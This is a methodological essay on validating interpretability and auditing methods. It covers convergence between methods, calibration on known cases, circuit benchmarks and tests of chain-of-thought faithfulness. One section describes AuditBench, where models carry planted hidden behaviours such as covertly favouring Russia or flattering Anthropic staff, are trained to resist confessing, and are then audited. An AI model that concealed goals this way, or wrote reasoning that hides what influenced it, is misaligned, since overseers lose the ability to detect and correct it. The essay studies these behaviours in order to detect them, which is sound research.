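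### A proposed rule for convergence

Mechanistic Validity's *How to Run a Convergence Check*, an unsigned and undated online guide, proposes a fixed procedure for comparing methods at the level of components. With no named author or institution behind it, the proposal has to stand on its reasoning. A researcher runs at least two methods from different "evidence families", such as structural methods that analyse weights and causal methods that intervene on activations. Thresholds turn each method's scores into a list. For example, activation patching nominates a head if its effect is at least 10% of the full model's score, and EAP nominates the top fifth. The researcher then calculates the Jaccard index for each pair of lists:

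- 0.7 or more is strong convergence
- 0.4 to 0.7 is moderate
- 0.1 to 0.4 is weak
- below 0.1, for methods from different families, the claim about the circuit is "underdetermined" until a further experiment decides between the lists

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* adds a pass mark of 0.5 for circuits of up to 20 components.

Much of this is good practice. Requiring methods from different families prevents a researcher from counting two ablation methods as separate evidence. The project also reports its own failure, in which a weight-based classifier and EAP selected almost entirely different heads for both name completion and subject–verb agreement. It lists three possible reasons: one method is flawed, the methods are sensitive to different real properties, or the target is underspecified.

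The results above cast doubt on the fixed thresholds, however. In the study by Li and Subramani, EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so a figure above the pass mark can come from components that every task uses. The overlap between ACDC's own circuits in the largest Pythia model would count as weak convergence, although the circuits performed equally well on one another's samples. These circuits contain hundreds or thousands of edges, and the pass mark was meant for 20 components, but the four bands have no such limit.

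The bands also don't account for the length of the lists. Two random lists that each contain a fifth of GPT-2 small's heads have an expected index of about 0.11, which is enough to count as weak convergence. If patching selects ten heads and EAP selects 29, the index can't exceed 10/29 = 0.34, even if EAP's list contains all ten.

Some of the rules conflict. The criterion requires different evidence families, but it also accepts any two methods from different rows of a table. EAP and activation patching have separate rows in that table, even though both are causal. In the guide's reporting template, one pair at 0.5 is enough to pass, while one pair below 0.1 makes the claim underdetermined. With three or more methods, the same circuit can meet both conditions.

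The procedure would work better if researchers compared the overlap index with measured baselines instead of applying the same bands to every pair of methods. For each pair, a researcher can report how much each method's list overlaps with its list from a repeat run, and how much overlap random lists and an unrelated task produce. An index of 0.3 would be strong evidence if each method overlaps with its own repeat at 0.4 and the two methods overlap at 0.05 on unrelated tasks. The researcher can then write down what each circuit predicts before removing the components that only one method selected from the full model, both singly and together.

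## Testing methods on cases where the answer is known

When two methods select different circuits, researchers need to calibrate the methods on cases with known answers to tell which circuit is right. No measure of agreement between the methods can show this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, an instrument that measures the wavelengths in light. Hydrogen emits a well-known set of wavelengths called the Balmer series. If the new spectrometer reproduces them, physicists have some reason to trust its results for a substance that nobody has measured. If it doesn't, they have a reason to distrust it, however well it agrees with another new spectrometer.

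Adjusting a method until it passes is riskier. The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo searched for particles with a third or two thirds of the electron's charge. His apparatus at first gave a continuous range of charges, which conflicted with decades of evidence that charge comes in whole units. He moved two plates further apart, obtained only whole units, and reported finding no fractional charges. The continuous range did show that something was wrong with the apparatus. But whole units were also one of the two possible answers to his question, so he needed a separate reason to think that the adjusted apparatus could still have detected a fractional charge.

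### Reliable procedures or agreeing ones

The philosopher Robert Hudson argues in *Seeing Things* (2014) that scientists rely on calibrated, reliable procedures more than on agreement between methods. They first establish that a procedure is reliable and then believe its results for that reason. *Robustness analysis versus reliable process reasoning* (Lisciandra, 2014) reports that Hudson supports his view with episodes from physics and biology, and that he considers attempts to formalise the argument from coincidence unsuccessful.

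Philosophers disagree about why biologists rejected the mesosome. Hudson argues that they did so because they worked out which ways of preparing bacteria were reliable. Sylvia Culp had already defended agreement between methods in *Defending Robustness* (1994), arguing that biologists rejected the mesosome because the more robust body of evidence ended up against it. Both accounts fit much of the history, since biologists judged the preparations partly by comparing their results.

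Defenders of robustness have two good replies to Hudson. First, the known answers often come from agreement between methods. Physicists trust the wavelengths of hydrogen because many instruments have measured them, and geologists even recalibrate one dating method against another. Second, calibration only covers cases that resemble the known ones. When a researcher applies a method to something new, a second method that would fail for different reasons is a useful check on whether the calibration still holds.

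Hudson's point matters more in AI than in physics because so few AI methods have been calibrated. Without cases where the answer is known, the detection and false-alarm rates used in the argument from coincidence are guesses.

### Weber's gravitational-wave detectors

In the late 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that general relativity predicts. According to a National Academies history, when he started, other physicists thought the attempt would take a century of experimental work.

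Weber's detector was an aluminium bar that a passing gravitational wave would set vibrating very slightly. Heat also makes a bar vibrate, so he used two bars far apart and counted the moments when both signals crossed a threshold. Some of these coincidences happen by chance. To estimate how many, he shifted one record in time against the other, which removes the effect of any common cause, and counted again. He found more coincidences without the shift. His evidence was therefore agreement between two instruments, compared with a sensible baseline.

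In one experiment, gravitational waves seemed to arrive about 1,000 times as often as general relativity implied, according to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*. Six other experiments looked for them and found nothing.

#### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins followed the dispute as it happened, driving across the United States in 1972 and 1975 to collect physicists' reasons for changing their minds (Collins 2011). In *Changing Order* (1985), he argued that these reasons alone could not have settled the question. A good detector gives correct results, but the correct result depended on whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, and physicists could only find that out with a good detector. Collins called this circle the *experimenters' regress*. He thought that scientists escape it by negotiation, in which their careers and social interests play a part.

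The circle doesn't arise when everyone can see whether a device works, which they couldn't with gravitational wave detectors. Collins also studied a physicist who struggled to build a type of laser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Collins accepts that nobody doubted when that laser was working, because it could vaporise concrete.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), and the encyclopedia entry he co-wrote sets out the evidence. Weber's critics had injected pulses of known energy into their own bars and detected them. Neither they nor Weber could detect such pulses with his method of analysis. The calibration therefore supported the critics' null results and counted against Weber's method.

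The critics had also found faults in Weber's work. He admitted that a programming error had produced false coincidences. Worse, he had reported coincidences between data from two detectors that were recorded four hours apart. No gravitational wave could have caused those, so his procedure could find agreement between data with no signal in common.

#### Would a real wave look like the pulses?

Weber objected that real waves might differ from the injected pulses. He accepted that the critics' linear method was better at detecting short pulses, but suggested that real pulses were longer than physicists expected and that his own nonlinear method was better suited to them. He also suggested that a wave might release energy already stored in the bar, which would make the detector far more sensitive than physicists usually calculated.

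Both suggestions were testable. The critics applied Weber's nonlinear method to their own data and searched for long pulses, but found nothing. Ronald Drever and his collaborators tested the idea of stored energy by injecting pulses too weak to detect, to see whether the bar would amplify them. None became detectable in two months. They also injected trains of five equal pulses. If the first pulses had used up the stored energy, the last should have looked weaker, but the pulse height did not change significantly.

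Weber did not reject calibration itself. In notes on a Cardiff University website, Collins remarks that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by refusing to accept electrostatic calibration, which uses an electric force to disturb the bar. He could also have rejected calibration by rotating weights, on the ground that the changing pull of a nearby mass is not a wave.

#### What settled the matter

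By about 1975 almost no other physicist believed Weber, though he defended his results until he died in 2000. Several findings together had decided the matter, rather than any single test. Calibration showed that the critics' detectors worked for the signals most physicists expected, tests of Weber's suggestions dealt with the most obvious ways real signals might differ, and the errors in his analysis gave another explanation for his coincidences. In *Persistent evidential discordance*, Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024) use the episode to argue that collecting more data of the same kind often can't resolve such a conflict, but information about how each group produced its data can. For example, the four-hour gap came to light from the times of the recordings, which the coincidences themselves could not reveal.

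Later experiments supported the critics. One group built detectors as similar to Weber's as possible, tried both methods of analysis and found nothing. Physicists did not detect gravitational waves until 2015, with much more sensitive instruments. Weber was right that the waves exist, but his method had not measured them.

Franklin seems right that the physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results. No formal rule forced them to, but that doesn't show that their careers or social interests decided the matter. Collins is still right that calibrating with a substitute signal assumes that the substitute resembles the real thing in the ways that matter. As with Schupbach's rival explanations, researchers can only test the differences that somebody has thought of. Franklin concedes that the choice of substitute was more open to question here than in most physics experiments, where it is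 clearly adequate. AI researchers usually face the same doubt. They can plant a deceptive tendency in a model, but they don't know how closely it resembles one that arises by itself.

### Random weights as a negative control

The simplest case with a known answer is one where there is nothing to find. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) applied this idea to feature attribution for images by replacing the learned weights of trained classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map of the pixels that led it to classify an image as "bird" should look very different from the trained network's map. For some methods, including guided backpropagation, the maps hardly changed. They mostly traced the outlines of objects, which are already in the image.

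Comparing methods could easily miss this fault. Two methods that both trace outlines would agree closely, and people would find their maps convincing because outlines look like sensible explanations. However, the test can only expose a failure. If a method's maps change when the weights do, the method is responding to the weights in some way, but its maps may still be wrong.

### Networks with known circuits

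To test whether a circuit is right, researchers need a network whose circuit they know. A program called Tracr can compile a short algorithm directly into a transformer's weights, but most of those weights are zero and the result is very unlike an ordinary trained network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new networks to have the same circuits and collected them in *InterpBench*. During training, they copied activations from one input's run into another's. Copying a component that belonged to the circuit had to change the output as it would in the original algorithm, and copying any other component had to leave the output unchanged. The collection contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr algorithms and one on a simplified version of the name-completion circuit.

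Gupta and colleagues tested how well five methods separated the edges in the circuit from the rest in 16 of these networks. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which learns which components to switch off. A randomly chosen ACDC result has about a 74% chance of being better than a randomly chosen result from subnetwork probing. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, while plain EAP did badly. An earlier comparison of ACDC and subnetwork probing, on circuits that people had found by hand, was inconclusive.

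*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes one network trained with a known circuit for name completion and also measures how well circuits reproduce the behaviour of ordinary models. The second measure is the average gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's over many circuit sizes, so lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit (AUC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (gap, lower is better) |
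|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact activation patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching ranked first on GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly because they ran it on fewer examples and because it estimates each edge's effect separately. Information flow routes selects edges by the similarity between one component's output and the next one's input. It found the known circuit as well as one version of EAP-IG did, but its circuits reproduced GPT-2's behaviour poorly.

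Results from a single trained network are not enough to reject a method. Random scores should average 0.5, but three sets of them averaged 0.44, so differences of several points may be noise. ACDC, which also works by patching, did well on the 16 networks in InterpBench. The result still shows that how well a circuit reproduces behaviour and how well it matches the true circuit are separate questions.

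Other researchers have since entered methods in a competition based on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects were both particularly effective for finding circuits. The first result gives Hudson's opponents some support, because combining methods helped on a test that was independent of those methods. But the competition scored circuits by how well they reproduced the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show that the circuits found by combining methods were closer to the truth.

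### Models with planted behaviours

A model organism plays the same role for methods that look for a behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One version secretly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. (Other teams have built model organisms for backdoors and for awareness of being tested.)

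The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, again in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. A language model acting as an investigator questioned each one and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and the researchers varied its other tool.

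| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

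Steering the models towards honesty lowered the success rate. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the investigator followed those false leads. A researcher who had only compared the confessions with another measure that also looked suspicious might have mistaken them for real findings.

All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. With ten guesses per model, an investigator can also be right by luck. Flattery is a common fault in language models, so an investigator that always listed it would be right about every flattery model without learning anything from the audit. One way to estimate the effect of luck would be to score each model's ten guesses against the other models' planted behaviours. If the investigator lists "flattery" just as often for the models that secretly favour Russia, then listing it for the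 flattery models is weak evidence of detection.

### Are planted properties easier to detect?

The usual objection to such benchmarks is a version of Weber's. Planted properties may be easier to find than natural ones, so a method's success on them would be weak evidence that it works on ordinary models. Sheshadri and colleagues take this seriously, citing Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, and that simple techniques can reveal what some of these models were trained on.

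AuditBench also contains evidence for the objection. The success rate across tools averaged 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned them from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Having the model continue raw text worked in 83% to 87% of audits of the document-trained models, possibly because those models had learned about their behaviour from raw text. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

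Planting can make detection harder as well. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models specifically to resist confessing, while a model that picked up a bad habit by accident might admit to it. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their trained networks were very small, perhaps because training continued until the networks matched the algorithms perfectly. This could explain why plain EAP, which relies on gradients, did badly. They describe InterpBench as a worst case, meaning that a method that fails on it will also fail on large models. That doesn't follow if the method fails because of how they trained the networks. So a method's detection rate on natural cases could be higher or lower than its rate on planted ones.

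Drever's experiments suggest testing specific objections to the planted cases instead of accepting or dismissing the cases wholesale. A critic should name a difference from natural cases that might matter, and the researchers should then vary it. If a critic worries that narrow fine-tuning leaves an obvious trace, the researchers can mix the planted examples with increasing amounts of ordinary training data and see whether the detection rate falls while the behaviour remains.

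If the clean models are all copies of the original model without any fine-tuning, a method that only detects fine-tuning will look perfect. A fair comparison uses clean models that were fine-tuned in the same way on harmless material, such as invented documents about a model that likes to recommend gardening.

### A worked example with clean models

Suppose researchers have 20 planted models and 20 clean ones prepared in this way, and a method gives these results:

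| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 18 | 2 |
| Clean | 3 | 17 |

The detection rate is 18/20 = 90%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 97%. The false-alarm rate is 3/20 = 15%, with an interval of 5% to 36%. (These are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples.) The likelihood ratio of a positive result is

0.90 / 0.15 = 6

so a flag multiplies the odds that a model has the property by six.

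The ratio of 6 is itself uncertain. The standard error of its logarithm is approximately

√(1/18 − 1/20 + 1/3 − 1/20) = 0.54

which gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 17. Most of the uncertainty comes from the term 1/3, because there were only three false alarms. If the researchers tested 100 planted models instead of 20 and the rates stayed the same, the interval would hardly change. If they tested 100 clean models, it would narrow to between 3.7 and 9.8. Money spent on clean models is therefore often better value, though benchmarks tend to consist of planted ones.

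A perfect score on 20 clean models would also be weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. A method with a false-alarm rate of 14% would correctly clear all 20 about one time in twenty. To show that the rate is below 1%, which matters when the property is rare, the researchers would need about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

### When two methods raise the same false alarms

Clean models can also reveal a shared fault, much as keeping the particles away would in Staley's example of the two detectors.

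Suppose a second method also flags 18 of the planted models and 3 of the clean ones. If its false alarms are unrelated to those of the first method, the two should share 3 × 3/20 = 0.45 false alarms on average. They would share at least one about 40% of the time, so a single shared false alarm is little evidence of a common cause. They would share at least two only 4.6% of the time, and all three only 1 time in 1,140. If they do share all three, the researchers should look for a common cause, such as an odd phrase in the training data of those models.

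If the two methods' errors are independent, both will flag 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of planted models and 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of clean ones, so a positive from both multiplies the odds that a model is planted by 36. If they share all their false alarms but still miss planted models independently, both will flag 15% of clean models, and the multiplier falls to 0.81/0.15 = 5.4, slightly less than the 6 from one method alone.

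Alternatively, the three models may not be clean. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that they did not remove the original model's existing quirks, so an auditor may find a real problem that nobody planted. If both methods flag the same supposedly clean model, someone should read its transcripts before counting a false alarm against either method.

The planted models allow a similar check on what the methods miss. Each method missed 2 of 20, so if their misses were unrelated, they would share 0.2 misses on average and would share both only once in 190 times. The number of planted models that both methods flagged is a poor measure of whether their misses are related, because two methods that each flag 18 of 20 must flag at least 16 of the same models.

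## Finding the cause of a disagreement

Calibration can show how often each of two methods is wrong, but not why they disagree about a particular model. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros recommend finding the cause by tracing each method's *line of evidence*, the sequence of steps that leads from raw data to a claim. They take the term from the philosopher Nora Boyd. In an AI evaluation, the steps might be choosing the prompts, collecting the replies, deciding which replies to score, scoring them, applying a threshold and stating what the score means.

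Good records state what each step is supposed to do. A step may fail, as when a script meant to read whole transcripts cuts off the ends. Or every step may work as intended but depend on an assumption that makes the method unsuitable for the question. Weber, for example, had to assume that gravitational waves would arrive at frequencies near 1,660 Hz, because his bar was sensitive only to a narrow range. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros add that the two methods may have addressed different questions from the start.

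Comparing two lines of evidence step by step shows where they differ. Weber and his critics used different sensors, bar materials, electronics and algorithms for picking out pulses. Any of these could have caused the disagreement, and swapping one step at a time tests each of them. The critics tried Weber's algorithm and still got a null result, so the algorithm alone couldn't explain the disagreement.

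### The order of the search

It saves work to look for the possible causes in a fixed order. Each has its own pattern in the data.

1. **Noise.** Run each method again on the same cases. If two methods differ only by noise, and are equally noisy, they should disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with its own repeat. If two judge models each change their verdict on 10% of transcripts when rerun, noise can explain a disagreement on 10% of transcripts but not on 27%. The disputed cases should also change from run to run.

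2. **Different models, inputs or settings.** Check the model version, the prompts, the sampling settings, any limit on length and which cases each method left out. The sign is a disagreement that depends on one of these. If one judge reads only the start of each transcript, most of the disputes will be about long transcripts, and they will disappear when both judges read the same text.

3. **Different definitions of the target.** Here the disagreements mostly go one way, and a person who reads the disputed cases can predict each method's verdict from its instructions. Often one definition is narrower, so that almost everything that meets it also meets the other.

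4. **A fault in one method.** The disputes cluster around something irrelevant to either definition, such as the language of the prompt or the order of the options. The faulty method is also likely to get some known cases wrong.

5. **A wrong assumption or reference value.** All results that depend on it are off in the same direction, often by the same proportion. Methods that share it agree with one another but not with a method that doesn't use it.

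6. **A new fact about the model.** The disagreement survives the other checks, appears in some models or situations but not in others, and implies something about the model that nobody has tested yet.

Noise comes first because it is easy to check and, if it explains the disagreement, no other cause is needed. Differences in definition come before faults because a method that correctly measures something else isn't faulty, and trying to fix it would destroy a good measurement. A new fact about the model comes last because any of the other causes can look like one, and because it is the explanation researchers would most like to publish.

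A disagreement can have several causes. After finding one, a researcher should estimate how much of the disagreement it accounts for and keep looking for the causes of the rest.

### Three classifiers and 10,276 reasoning traces

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) provides enough detail to work through most of this procedure. Young gave twelve open-weight reasoning models 498 questions, each with five types of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. For example, a sycophancy hint might be a professor's suggestion, and a consistency hint might be an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. Young kept the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, and counted its written reasoning as "faithful" if it acknowledged the hint.

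Three classifiers judged the same cases:

- A set of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found 74.4% of them faithful.
- A pipeline, which applied the patterns and then sent the cases without a match to a panel of three judge models, found 82.6% faithful.
- Claude Sonnet 4, a judge model that had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found 69.7% faithful.

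The pipeline and Sonnet differed most on sycophancy hints. Their lines of evidence for these hints look like this:

| Step | Pipeline | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,034 switches after a sycophancy hint | The same |
| Text | The reasoning, cut to 4,000 characters for the three judges | The reasoning, with no limit mentioned |
| Question | Does a pattern match? If not, do most of the judges find an acknowledgement? | Did the hint serve as a reason for the answer? |
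| Result | 97.3% faithful | 53.9% faithful |

The counts behind the result are:

| | Sonnet: faithful | Sonnet: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Pipeline: faithful** | 1,095 | 883 |
| **Pipeline: unfaithful** | 2 | 54 |

The classifiers agreed on 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 cases, or 56.5%. The pipeline's verdict was "faithful" in 1,978 cases (97.2%) and Sonnet's in 1,097 (53.9%), so chance agreement is 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.537. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is therefore

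(0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06.

Given how often each classifier's verdict was "faithful", kappa could not have exceeded 0.064. The two classifiers agreed nearly as much as those rates allowed, because the pipeline had also accepted almost every case that Sonnet accepted. The low kappa by itself therefore doesn't show that the classifiers are almost unrelated.

#### Could it be noise?

Young reports no repeat runs of the judges, so we can check for noise only with these counts. If the two classifiers had the same definition and were equally noisy, the 885 disagreements should have split about 442 each way, with a standard deviation of 15. They split 883 to 2. McNemar's test, which Young uses, gives a statistic of (883 − 2)²/885 = 877, and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

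However, the test only shows that the two classifiers accept cases at different rates, which could also happen if Sonnet were noisy. Since the pipeline accepted nearly everything, random errors by Sonnet would mostly have turned "faithful" into "unfaithful". Comparing the two rows of the table gives better evidence against noise. Sonnet rejected 883 of the 1,978 cases that the pipeline accepted, or 45%. If it had been reversing verdicts at random at that rate, it would also have accepted about 25 of the 56 cases that the pipeline rejected, but it accepted only two.

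#### Did they read the same text?

The judges in the pipeline read shortened text, so they may have missed the later part of the reasoning. This can't explain much of the gap on sycophancy hints if Young's breakdown by hint type is right. On those hints, the patterns alone accepted 96.8% of the cases, so the judges added only about ten of the pipeline's 1,978 acceptances.

That breakdown, however, implies an overall rate of 81.9% for the patterns, not the 74.4% given elsewhere in the paper. Its figures for the pipeline and Sonnet do match their totals. Either the breakdown or the overall rate for the patterns must be wrong or come from a different version of the patterns. If 74.4% is correct, the judges added about 840 cases overall, and the shortened text could matter more. Young has published the verdicts on every case, so someone could settle this by counting them.

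#### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The instructions explain the disagreement better. Young describes a common case where the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the problem and says it also arrives at B. The pipeline accepts this because the hint appears in the text. Sonnet rejects it because the text presents the answer as the model's own conclusion. Young calls these two standards *mention* and *dependence*.

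The difference between mention and dependence fits the 883-to-2 split well. A model can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason, but can hardly do the reverse, so the stricter standard should accept a subset of what the looser one accepts. It did in 1,095 of 1,097 cases. A judge that was too harsh could also produce a one-sided split, so the counts alone don't prove that the definitions differ. Together with the instructions and the examples, though, they make a difference in definitions the most likely cause.

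The better standard depends on the purpose. Someone monitoring a model's reasoning for signs of outside influence may only need it to mention the hint. A mention isn't enough for someone who wants to know why the model chose B, because reasoning that mentions the professor and then describes the choice as independent could be quite misleading.

The results show that the word "faithfulness" covers at least two properties, each of which could be objective. Whether a text mentions a professor, for example, is a question with very little room for interpretation. Young therefore goes too far in presenting the results as evidence that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model.

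#### Disagreements that the definitions can't explain

If dependence requires mention, Sonnet should never accept a case that the pipeline correctly rejects. In fact it did so 722 times over the five hint types, or in 7% of all cases:

| Hint type | Pipeline accepts, Sonnet rejects | Sonnet accepts, pipeline rejects | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
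| Metadata | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grader | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unethical | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

In these 722 cases, one of the classifiers probably made a mistake. In one of Young's examples for metadata hints, a model chose the answer "most consistent with the expected format". No pattern matched, but Sonnet classified the phrase as an implicit reference to the hint. Either the pipeline missed an acknowledgement or Sonnet mistook an ordinary remark for one. Shortening the text may also have caused disagreements, because the pipeline's judges would not see a reference after the 4,000th character. Running Sonnet on the shortened text would show how many of its acceptances disappear.

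Comparing only the overall rates is risky, as the grader hints show. The pipeline accepted 80.6% and Sonnet 77.7%, but the two classifiers disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 cases, or 19%. The gap is small because disagreements in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Young concludes from the small gap that the choice of classifier barely matters for grader hints. That may be true of the average over all of them, but the choice still affects which pieces of reasoning a reader would distrust.

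#### An assumption behind all three rates

All three classifiers assume that the hint caused the switch. But if two answers are about equally plausible to a model, almost any change to the prompt might make it switch from one to the other. Its reasoning could then mention the professor, describe a real analysis and be accurate. The pipeline would accept that reasoning and Sonnet would reject it, so such cases may account for some of the 883.

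Comparing the classifiers can't reveal this problem, because all of them start from the same 10,276 cases. A researcher could replace the hints with neutral sentences of the same length and count how often the models still switch to the same wrong answers.

#### The reversed rankings

The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve under the pipeline (98.9%) but seventh under Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%). The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.90, so twelve models are too few to show how closely they agree.

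This may be a discovery about Qwen, though not necessarily about the other models. A stricter standard could have lowered every model's rate by the same amount and left their order unchanged. But Qwen's rate fell by 30.6 points, which suggests that it tends to mention hints and then present its answer as independent.

A stricter standard can't explain OLMo's result, because it can't raise a model's rate and OLMo's was 9.1 points higher under Sonnet. Of OLMo's 997 cases, Sonnet must have accepted at least 90 or so that the pipeline rejected, which suggests a fault in one of the classifiers. Perhaps OLMo refers to hints in words that the pipeline misses.

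Part of the reversal may also come from differences in which hints made each model switch its answer. The study only includes questions where a model switched, so each model has its own set of cases. A model that switched mostly after sycophancy hints would fall further under Sonnet than one that switched mostly after grader hints, even if both wrote in the same way. Comparing models separately for each type of hint would remove this effect.

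The study's main limitation is that no human labelled any of the cases, so it cannot estimate how often each classifier is wrong by its own standard. All three classifiers also read only the visible reasoning, which may not reflect what happened inside the model.

Young also cites a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 from earlier work by Yanda Chen and colleagues. The pipeline gave 94.8% and Sonnet gave 74.8%, and Young attributes the differences to different constructs. But the earlier study also used a different prompt and a different version of DeepSeek-R1, and its classifier was based on a Sonnet model. Until somebody runs the classifiers on the same outputs, the difference in constructs is only one of several possible causes.

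### When a concept leaves the choice open

Scores for explanations of a model's predictions can also disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines the scoring of feature attributions and *rationales*, which are lists of the features that supposedly explain a prediction. Here, an explanation is "faithful" if it accurately represents the model's behaviour, which differs from the meanings of the word in Young's study. The paper distinguishes three sources of disagreement between the scores.

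| Source of disagreement | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | Must an explanation match the model's internal computation, or is it enough that removing the listed features lowers the score? | An argument about what faithfulness is |
| Choices that the concept leaves open | Does a list of words claim that those words are enough for the prediction, or that the prediction depends on them? | The purpose of the explanation |
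| Errors in measuring a fixed target | Two procedures approximate the same agreed set of comparisons, and one does it badly | Validation, for instance by checking whether the procedures agree |

Anyone who uses agreement as validation should expect two scores to converge only if they have the same fixed target. If the concept left a choice open and the scores reflect different choices, they can disagree even when both are free of error.

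Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement in the literature comes from such choices. They rewrite eight existing scores in a common form:

Faithfulness = A[ℓ(s(x), s(x′))]

where s(x) is the model's score for the original input and s(x′) is its score for an altered one. Three choices determine the result: which altered inputs to use, what counts as a favourable response by the model (ℓ), and how to combine the responses (A), usually by averaging. The explanation enters through the altered inputs or through ℓ. Each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original score did, so the differences between them are differences in what the scores define, not in how accurately somebody calculates them.

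#### Two correct scores with opposite rankings

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two of these scores in 2020. *Sufficiency* measures how much the model's score falls when only the listed words remain, so a lower value is better. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much it falls when the listed words are deleted, so a higher value is better.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities that a very short film review is positive:

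| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| brilliant, not dull | 0.90 |
| brilliant | 0.85 |
| not dull | 0.70 |
| brilliant, dull | 0.50 |
| not | 0.40 |

One explanation lists only the word "brilliant" and another lists only "not".

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
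| "not" | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |

Sufficiency ranks "brilliant" above "not", and comprehensiveness reverses the order. Both rankings describe the model correctly. The word "brilliant" alone is almost enough for the prediction, but removing "not" weakens the prediction more than removing "brilliant" does, because "dull" then counts against the film. The probabilities contain no noise and both calculations are correct, so repeating the measurements would give the same reversal.

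Shanklin and colleagues construct a similar case with four yes-or-no features and a third score, *infidelity*, which checks whether the attribution values predict how the model's score changes. A different explanation ranks best on each of the three scores. In their example, adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so such reversals can occur without words like "dull" that lower it.

#### Does the purpose settle the choice?

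As a remedy, they propose choosing a score according to the explanation's purpose. They test this on the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants to give the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved reference applicant's score among the factors.

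Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's predicted log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments raise the log-odds by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's use of credit, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

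Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of the notices favours comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, because a notice should explain where the application fell short. They find that this purpose doesn't settle how to treat joint effects. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would handle this example better, but it would miss a penalty that applies if *either* of two factors is bad, since correcting one leaves the penalty in place.

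Their case against the first source of disagreement, the concept itself, is weaker. They argue that the eight scores share a standard of accuracy because all of them test a claim against the model's responses to altered inputs. But their common form only allows scores of that kind, and they set aside evaluations that change the model itself, such as retraining it without certain features. The comparison may therefore have left out scores based on a different concept of faithfulness. In interpretability research, some methods study outputs and others are meant to describe the computation inside the model, so their results could still disagree because the concepts differ.

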